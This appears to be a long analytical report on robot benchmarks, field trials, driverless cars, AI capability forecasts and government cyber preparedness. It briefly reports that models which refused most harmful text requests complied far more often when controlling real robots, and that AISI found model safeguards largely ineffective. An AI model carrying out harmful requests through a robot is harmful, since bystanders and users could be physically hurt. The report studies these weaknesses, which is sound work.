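| RoboDojo | 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks on real two-armed robots | Success rates, alongside those of human operators |
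| RoboLab | 120 simulated tasks, mostly picking things up and placing them | Success rates |

#### RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. A tester arranges a scene and writes an instruction. A central server picks two models at random without naming them, and the tester runs one after the other from nearly the same starting position. The tester then says which did better and why, and gives each a progress score from 0 to 100.

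The ranking extends a standard formula for paired contests:

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the two models' ability ratings. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and the ratings differ by about 1.1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, because the odds multiply to nine to one. Researchers can therefore compare two models that have never been tested against each other. Atreya and colleagues added terms for how hard a task is and how well it suits each model, because a task that is trivial or impossible for both reveals little about which is better.

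The method was checked using 612 paired comparisons of seven models and a full set of 4,284 attempts, in which every model tried every task. The paired comparisons came closer to the ranking from the full set than conventional testing did.

A rating does not show how often a robot succeeds, since the best of several poor models still ranks first. The ranking also depends on volunteers. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams offered to test other people's models but often did not finish their assigned comparisons. RoboArena now marks models that have too few comparisons. One of these, from the Chinese company Spirit, was competing for first place when the post appeared.

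#### RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models under fixed conditions. Its real-world rigs hold the cameras, lights and robot arms in set positions, and staff use an image of the intended layout, overlaid on the live picture, to help them put every object back in the same place. Each model gets ten attempts at each of the 18 real-world tasks. For comparison, experienced people operated the same robots remotely.

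| Success rate, July 2026 | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 76.0% | 100% |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% | – |
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The operators succeeded on every real attempt, so the arms, grippers and cameras were good enough for the tasks and the models were the weak point. The operators were exceptionally skilled, with more than 1,500 hours of practice each, and had helped to record the training data.

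π0.5 had the best result on real robots, with 23 successes in 180 attempts. Its success rate was 22% on one type of robot and 3% on another. The simulated scores were a rough guide to the real ones at best. Of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested both ways, InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots.

Spirit's low scores on RoboDojo are hard to reconcile with its high rank in RoboArena. The two benchmarks may have tested different versions of Spirit, and RoboArena runs models on a single arm without tuning them for its tasks, while RoboDojo uses two-armed robots. Benchmarks often disagree in this way. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by the group Grid Robotics, cites an index of 22 robot benchmarks. Of the 23 models that ranked in the top three on at least one benchmark, 13 ranked in the bottom half on another.

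#### RoboLab

On 5 December 2026, the best system on NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard was AMP1, which uses a language model as an agent and had a success rate of 86%. The next best system had 57%, and π0.5 had 28%. The leaderboard has changed quickly. NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy ranked first when the blog post on leaderboards appeared, but by December ten systems had overtaken it.

NVIDIA reports that RoboLab ranks models in much the same order as RoboArena does on real robots. This supports using RoboLab to choose between models, but not to predict that AMP1 would succeed 86% of the time on a real robot. The two rankings may also match less closely for new kinds of system. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no study that checks whether simulated rankings hold on real robots when a general-purpose model directs the robot.

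### Weaknesses of robot benchmarks

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) surveyed 582 papers published between 2023 and May 2026. Over 70% of the papers with simulated tests used at least one of three benchmarks: LIBERO, SimplerEnv or CALVIN. The best models now score above 98% on LIBERO, and chance or small differences in set-up could explain the gaps between them, which are within about two percentage points. The same generation of models scores about 40–55% on RoboCasa, a harder set of kitchen tasks.

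High scores can also fall sharply after small changes to a test. Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO scored around 50% on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the scenes and instructions. However, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that a system using a general-purpose model reached 94% on LIBERO-PRO within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

The survey found that standard simulated benchmarks correlate only weakly with performance on real robots. A simulator can predict real performance well if its designers match it to a particular robot, camera view and type of task, and then check it against real trials. SimplerEnv passed this check for its original robots but failed to predict the results of some newer models.

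Trials on real robots are often too small to give a clear result. Many studies make only 10 to 20 attempts per task, and only 17% of the papers report a confidence interval or something similar. A robot that succeeds in nine out of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. NVIDIA calculates that it takes 1,030 attempts to narrow the range to 88–92%.

Most papers report little besides the success rate, which doesn't show whether a robot took ten times as long as a person or pressed hard enough to crack a plate. Tests on short tasks also don't show how errors accumulate over longer ones. A robot that performs each step correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

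### General-purpose models in control of robots

Models such as GPT-6 Astra can also control robots, either by writing movement commands or by calling tools such as a program that works out how to grasp an object. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Astra succeeded on 22.5% of attempts at RoboDojo's simulated tasks, ahead of all 40 models then on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, released a little over four months earlier, succeeded on 0.9%.

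Astra's strengths differ from those of specialised models. It succeeded on 31% of attempts at tasks with open-ended instructions, compared with less than 1% for Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA. On precise tasks, Astra succeeded on 4% of attempts and Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA on 8%. General knowledge helps a model decide what to do with an unfamiliar object, but it is much less help when the model has to line up a tube with a hole.

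Other groups soon got much higher scores from the same model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects several of them.

| How researchers set up GPT-6 Astra | Success on RoboDojo's simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| Direct control, with a recipe for each task | 22.5% |
| Recipes, experience from practice scenes and more reasoning | 37.8% |
| Tools developed on the benchmark's own tasks | 46.9% |
| A small set of general tools and no help with specific tasks | 69.9% |
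| The same tools and about a page of guidance per task | 85.0% |

The two highest scores deserve more caution because they come from the developers' own tests on public layouts. Even so, the scaffold clearly matters a lot, and comparing two robot scores means little unless the set-ups match. The gain Anthropic reported on this benchmark between two versions of Fable is better evidence of progress, provided Anthropic used the same set-up for both.

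Simulators also hide how slow these systems are, because many simulators pause while the model computes. One group estimated that RoboDojo's limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement per attempt, but the group's own system spent an average of 55 minutes computing. In a separate trial on a real robot, a general-purpose model took about 100 times as long as a person, mostly because of the time it spent reasoning. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), direct control used about 23 million tokens per attempt, nine times AISI's limit for a short hacking task.

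A natural solution is to let the general-purpose model decide what to do and a specialised one carry out the movements. Astra and π0.5 together succeeded on 48% of attempts at a selection of RoboDojo tasks, using a little over half as many tokens as Astra alone. However, Anthropic found that a specialised model usually did better alone than with a language model overseeing it. The best supervisors reduced its performance only slightly and helped with tasks it could not do alone.

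*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on real hardware, using robot arms, dexterous hands, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Astra could operate all of them, but its success rate depended heavily on the task.

Safeguards against harmful requests also seem to work less well on robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study of six models that refused 72% of harmful requests in text, but only 18% when controlling a real robot. A developer that tests refusals only in conversation could badly overestimate how safe its model is on a robot.

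### Epoch's review of what robots can do

Rivière and Denain assessed robots on 14 concrete tasks in February 2026. They placed each task on one of five levels: early research, significant limits in the laboratory, validated in the laboratory, pilot deployment and production deployment. They considered the best robot of any shape for each task, but excluded machines that follow a script or that people control remotely.

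| Task | Level | Success rate | Time compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% | About the same |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in the laboratory | About 95% | 4 times as long |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 times as long for towels, at least 10 for jeans |
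| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits in the laboratory | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times as long |
| Assembling furniture | Early research | Only fragments shown | – |

Warehouse picking is the most advanced use of robots because companies control the surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan handles items from books to bags of sweets, but it works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't deal with an item. The figure of over 99% comes from interviews with roboticists, so it is less certain than a published count would be.

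Furniture assembly is at the other extreme. In the demonstration that came closest to it, a robot held planks in position while a person put in all the screws, and the robot could handle only one type of plank.

Moving around is generally easier for robots than handling objects. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it will miss a glass it is reaching for. Companies already use thousands of driverless trucks in mines. Small robots deliver food in parts of several cities, although the wheeled ones occasionally get stuck in the road.

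Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle than transfer, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Longer hours only partly make up for slowness, since a robot that takes four times as long as a person would do five hours of human work in a 20-hour day, less than a normal shift. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner may be out while the robot folds the laundry.

### Company trials since February

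In April the company Generalist announced GEN-1, a model pretrained on half a million hours of data from wearable devices that recorded people at work. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) gives the company's figures. GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% for models without pretraining. It assembled a box in 12 seconds, down from 34.

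Generalist tuned GEN-1 with about an hour of robot data for each task, so the 99% success rate is evidence of reliability at practised tasks, not of transfer to new ones. The company also reports that a robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row. Even with no failures in that run, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

Figure tested transfer much more directly in a September trial of its Helix 2.5 model. Its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. 爱范儿 reports that they fully completed the task in 237 of 420 attempts, which the company evaluated blind.

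*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the comparison model succeeded only 9% of the time. It had the same hardware and the same data on the specific tasks, but no pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour. Broad pretraining therefore made most of the difference. Figure ran the trial itself and chose the tasks, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

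A 56% success rate is still too low for most owners, who would have to check the work and often redo it. The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that robots failed about 88% of household tasks. Comparing this with Figure's 44% failure rate would exaggerate the progress, because the tasks and scoring were different.

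Physical Intelligence has also released a newer model, π0.7. The company says the model can fold laundry with a type of robot even though its training data included no examples of that type folding laundry. If this kind of transfer proves reliable, a developer would not need to collect new data for every job on every machine.

### Paid work

Customers who keep paying for a robot provide a different kind of evidence from a demonstration, which may be the best of many attempts. A robot in service has to cope with whatever arrives that day. In the most detailed case in Epoch's review, a robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. These figures come from the company, and towels for commercial laundries are much more uniform than a family's clothes.

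There is less evidence on humanoids in factories and warehouses. *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), from the market-research blog New Market Pitch, reports that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract. A person moving three boxes a minute would take about 14 working weeks to move 100,000. The total does not show how often the robot stops or needs help.

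The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids connect cables to battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability. This would be impressive, since flexible cables are hard for robots to handle. But even with 99% reliability, a robot making 1,000 connections a day would get about ten wrong, and someone would have to find and fix them.

Remote help can make a robot look more independent than it is. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but that people had to take control in many unusual cases. Buyers need the number of interventions per shift to work out how much labour a robot saves, but companies rarely publish it.

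### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer public record than any humanoid and give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

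This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than people in the conditions where they usually drive. Waymo did the analysis itself, but a modest error in choosing comparable drivers could not explain a difference that large. The cars have not driven far enough for a precise comparison of deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average driving over this distance would cause only about three.

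On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. Its cars kept operating on city streets.

The incident would not have changed the 82% figure, because nobody was hurt. An average also gives most weight to common situations. A car that handles ordinary traffic well could fail at almost every unusual road closure with little effect on its overall record. At half a million rides a week, a situation that arises once in a million rides comes up about every two weeks.

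Waymo's cars share software, so they are more likely than human drivers to all make the same mistake. If one car mishandles a situation, every car that meets it may do the same, as several did at the freeway closure. An earthquake or a large power cut could put hundreds of cars in an unfamiliar situation at once, and millions of uneventful miles would not show how they would behave.

One update to shared software can correct the whole fleet, but the company first has to find a fix. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and one still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

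### How fast robots are improving

Robots are improving quickly. On RoboLab, the best system in December 2026 succeeded about three times as often as π0.5, which Physical Intelligence published 20 months earlier. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes everyday challenges that included turning a key and spreading peanut butter. Their designer thought some would need a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots managed them within months using cameras alone. The robots were still far from reliable, with an average success rate of about 52%.

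None of this evidence gives a doubling time like METR's for software, and any estimate would depend on the measure used. Generalist's success rate rose from 64% to 99% in five months, an increase of about half, which implies a doubling time of eight months. But the average number of attempts per failure rose from about three to 100, which implies a doubling time of one month. Neither estimate is a sound basis for a forecast.

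METR avoids this problem by measuring the length of tasks, but length may be a poor guide to difficulty for robots. Turning a key takes a person a few seconds but is hard for a robot, while a warehouse robot can pick items all day. Nguyen and Fithian see physical tasks as a promising area for time horizons, but warn that the time a person takes may not be the best way to rank their difficulty. METR has found that horizons for operating a computer by mouse and screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* quotes this figure, but it doesn't apply to robots.

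A useful series would also need the same tasks, on the same machines, for several years. Robotics has mostly had new benchmarks, hardware and set-ups instead. RoboDojo's standard rigs could provide such a series if Chen and colleagues keep the 18 real tasks unchanged and run each new generation of models on them. The published results from July would be its first data point, and they date from before researchers began using GPT-6 Astra to control robots.

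## Rates of improvement and forecasts

Most forecasts of AI ability extend a past growth rate, so they depend heavily on which rate the forecaster chooses. From the same starting point, the published doubling times for software and hacking lead to two-year forecasts that differ by a factor of nine. Several prominent forecasts made before or during 2026 now look too cautious. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Critics dispute how much that study can show.

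### From a doubling time to a forecast

A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The table applies three published rates to a horizon of 40 hours, roughly the level reported for GPT-6 Astra.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | A 40-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original trend) | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 430 hours, or 11 work weeks |
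| 4.7 months (AISI's February estimate for hacking) | 5.9-fold | 34-fold | 1,400 hours, or 8 months of work |
| 3.6 months (reported for software in November) | 10-fold | 102-fold | 4,100 hours, or 2 years of work |

The same arithmetic gives a date for reaching a target:

months needed = d × log₂(target / current horizon)

Going from a 40-hour work week to a 2,000-hour work year takes 5.6 doublings, which is 20 months at the fastest rate and 40 at the slowest. The starting point matters less than the rate. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were only 20 hours, the date would be one doubling time later, which is between 3.6 and 7 months.

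The definition of a week can shift a forecast by about a year. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, started from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours and projected that agents would manage week-long tasks by 2028, month-long tasks by 2029 and year-long tasks by 2031. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time only if a week means 168 hours. With a 40-hour week, the same calculation gives early 2027 for week-long tasks, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached 40 hours in September 2026.

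### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's horizons come from one set of tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index merges the results of many benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula behind it, which uses the same statistics as exam marking:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

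The units of Epoch's scores are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia explains, so a score of 165 does not mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. The trend in the best score implied a score of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of that range.

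A score that high suggests growth has sped up, but there are two reasons for caution. No new model beat Claude Fable 5's 162 over the summer, so the best score fell behind the trend, and part of the jump only brought it back. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method on 4 November, between making the projection and publishing the new score.

### The falling cost of a given ability

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The paper tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

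That example is well above the average because costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye put the initial rate at 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier studies with figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Developers are losing money, so customers may be paying less than the models cost to run. Such a subsidy would exaggerate the rate of decline if it were growing, but would not affect it if it were constant.

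Falling costs matter because they let more people use an ability. At 13-fold a year, something that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two, so a teenager could afford an attack that only a well-funded group can afford now. On AISI's Zero Energy hacking range, the median cost of a solve fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released 11 weeks later. That 2.6-fold drop is close to the 2.5-fold drop that Roodman and Bye's initial rate implies over that period, though it comes from one network and two models.

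Lower prices also let attackers and defenders make more attempts. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate by Epoch that nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

Safeguards, as well as price, can keep people from using a closed model's abilities until an open-weight model matches them. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, an ability can spread from a leading company's servers to home computers in about a year. The ability to carry out long attacks may take longer to spread, since AISI found that open-weight models lagged further behind on its cyber ranges than on short tasks.

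### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she set her median higher in case growth had sped up.

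Three weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September with a reported horizon of one work week, or 40 hours, which is at the upper end of her original range with almost four months of the year left. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. Her first forecast was therefore probably too low and her second may be slightly too high, although METR changed its tasks in between.

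AISI's estimates of progress in hacking also proved too low. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it cut its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from eight months to 4.7, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend as well.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. Such progress could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The forecasting errors of 2026 are therefore a reason to consider growth faster than the trend possible, but not to assume it.

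### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It defines the milestones in its forecasts by what an AI company would choose to do.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
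| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts hardly changed in August, when Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

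The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
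| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's older model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

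The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic. Staff estimates are also doubtful evidence, because the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Such an unlikely result is a good reason both to revise the model and to question the measurement. METR treats both of its figures as rough. The direction of the update seems justified, but one uncertain estimate is weak evidence for moving a forecast by a year or more.

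Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). "Superhuman AI" may not match any of the AI Futures Project's milestones, so the two groups' dates are not directly comparable.

### Whether growth will speed up or slow down

Growth could accelerate because AI now helps to build its successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, doubling times will shrink. If every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from a work week to a work year in about 16 months instead of 20. After 36 months, the formula would give an infinite horizon. Physical limits would slow growth long before then, but even a modest feedback effect can make growth exceed any forecast with a fixed doubling time. In November Cotra argued that, if the acceleration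 compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

More computing power also supports continued growth. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Software is improving too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about one-sixth as much computing power as the year before to train a model of a given ability.

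Spending can't grow at this pace for long. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Fourfold annual growth would raise that to about $640 billion in two years and $2.5 trillion in three. Better software would partly offset a slowdown, but researchers need computing power to test new ideas as well as to train finished models.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more compute for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of compute. If Tadepalli is right, AI contributed less than METR guessed and the feedback effect is weaker. However, Claude Opus 5.5 got more out of limited compute than human experts did in TasteVal, so AI could partly make up for a shortage of compute.

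Weak judgement is a further obstacle. Agents still do badly on work that no program can score. If people had to do that work and it made up 20% of research, the overall speed-up would be at most fivefold, even if AI did the rest instantly. That would still be a very large gain. METR's raters thought newer models had improved at designing tests, but forecasts of full automation in 2027 depend on that improvement continuing on tasks where developers have the least training data and the slowest feedback.

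Tadepalli's strongest point is that METR's evidence covers only AI research. A Superhuman AI Researcher might still need years to collect the data needed for other professions, so the step to Top-Expert-Dominating AI could be slow even if the first milestone arrives on time. It might instead find ways to learn from much less data, but METR's assessment doesn't show which is more likely. None of these forecasts covers robots, which have no comparable growth trend.

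### No scale with equal steps

Lewis argues that judging whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which every step means the same gain in ability, as every degree means the same rise in temperature. No such scale exists for AI. Epoch's index has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024 while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, yet Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If ability were proportional to these horizons, the increase from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined.

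The index has equal steps only because its formula assumes that the same S-shaped curve describes every benchmark. Designers also choose tests that separate the current leading models. If the assumed curve is wrong and new tests spread similar models further apart, scores could keep rising steadily even while real progress slowed. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that both the index and METR's time horizons began rising faster during 2024. Lewis warns that a shared flaw in measurement could have caused both changes.

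The objection weakens general claims about the speed of progress, including the claim that a straight line on Epoch's chart means steady improvement. It also affects forecasts that convert a score into a milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Cotra adds that time horizons may lose their meaning for very long tasks, because a team can divide most month-long projects into shorter pieces. Agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks might then manage much larger projects, although she expects that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

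Forecasts of specific results largely avoid the problem, because they can be checked without a scale of general ability. One example is whether an agent can solve a network like Zero Energy for less than $20 by the end of 2027. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 would drop to about $13 by November 2027.

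## Government preparedness

AI models can gain a new hacking ability within months, while governments take years to replace equipment or pass a law. In 2026 cyber agencies responded mainly by asking organisations to take familiar precautions much faster. Many of these precautions are worth taking even if AI stops improving. Other measures, such as letting defensive AI agents act without human approval, make sense only if progress stays fast.

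### How much warning the open-weight lag gives

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so governments have roughly that long to prepare after a developer restricts access to a powerful hacking model. Most of what governments do takes longer. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has been in development for more than five years, as Martin reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). US federal agencies have until 2030 to replace their older cryptography, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, which have far fewer systems, expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, as Ma reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026).

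| Change | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| From a leading model that failed Zero Energy to one that solved it | About 2 months |
| Open-weight models match an earlier closed model at hacking | 4–7 months |
| Anthropic and OpenAI replace their older cryptography | Up to 7 months from December 2026 |
| US federal agencies do the same | 3–4 years from December 2026 |
| Britain passes its cyber security bill | More than 5 years so far |

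To be ready when open-weight models catch up with a new closed model, a government has to start any measure that takes a year five to eight months before the closed model appears. If it waits for test results, it will be late with almost any measure that takes longer than a round of software updates, so it has to start slow measures based on forecasts.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is uncertain, because open-weight developers may need longer to reproduce the jump of April 2026. But theft of a closed model's parameters would eliminate the lag. Safeguards will probably help little once an open-weight model is released, since The Decoder reports that AISI found the safeguards on the models it tested largely ineffective. Four months is a safer planning figure than seven, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early.

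### What cyber agencies ask for

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning on 22 June. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the NSA, the US National Security Agency. They asked leaders of organisations to do five things:

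- disconnect systems that do not need outside access
- install security fixes faster
- deal with equipment that its makers no longer support
- limit who can log in to critical systems
- rehearse for a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

The agencies gave no evidence for their timeline and admitted that none of the actions was new. But they predicted that models would exceed the industry's expectations, and GPT-6 Astra did so less than three months later.

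On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made more specific requests in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC wants organisations to start with their internet-facing systems. It wants them to remove what does not need to be there, install fixes on the rest "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously. If an organisation can't scan, fix or monitor an old internet-facing system, it should plan to replace or remove it and meanwhile assume that an intruder may already be inside. The NCSC also considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

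The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of basic official standards. Zero Energy alone can't establish this, as the NCSC acknowledges, because the models started with access to internal systems and nobody was watching for them. The NCSC also says such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only organisations with somebody ready to respond.

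The advice to install fixes faster is sound even if attackers gain little from AI. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. If they need two days to exploit it, an organisation that installs fixes once a month leaves each flaw open to attack for about 13 days on average. If AI cuts the two days to two hours, the average rises only to about 15 days. If the organisation also moves to daily updates, the average falls to about ten hours. A slow organisation can therefore gain much more from updating faster than it loses to faster attackers.

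Installing updates quickly has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The number of fixes is also growing. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Few organisations could test that many changes within hours, so it makes sense to reserve the tightest deadline for systems that outsiders can reach. New Zealand's NCSC prioritises administrators' login pages, old systems and computers that control physical equipment.

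By early November, experts had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws found. That month the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a surge, which is still a forecast. The agency's case for faster updates does not depend on it, because even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a fix.

### Replacing older cryptography

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found made the existing move to post-quantum algorithms more urgent. On 2 December NSA (2026) told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move, and to list where they use cryptography, assess the risk and replace the most exposed parts first.

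Even a distant threat can justify an early start, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until someone breaks the algorithm

If this holds, some data is already at risk. For example, a tax office might finish its migration at the end of 2030 and have to keep records secret for ten years. Any records it sends using the old algorithm in the last week before the switch would have to stay unreadable until the end of 2040.

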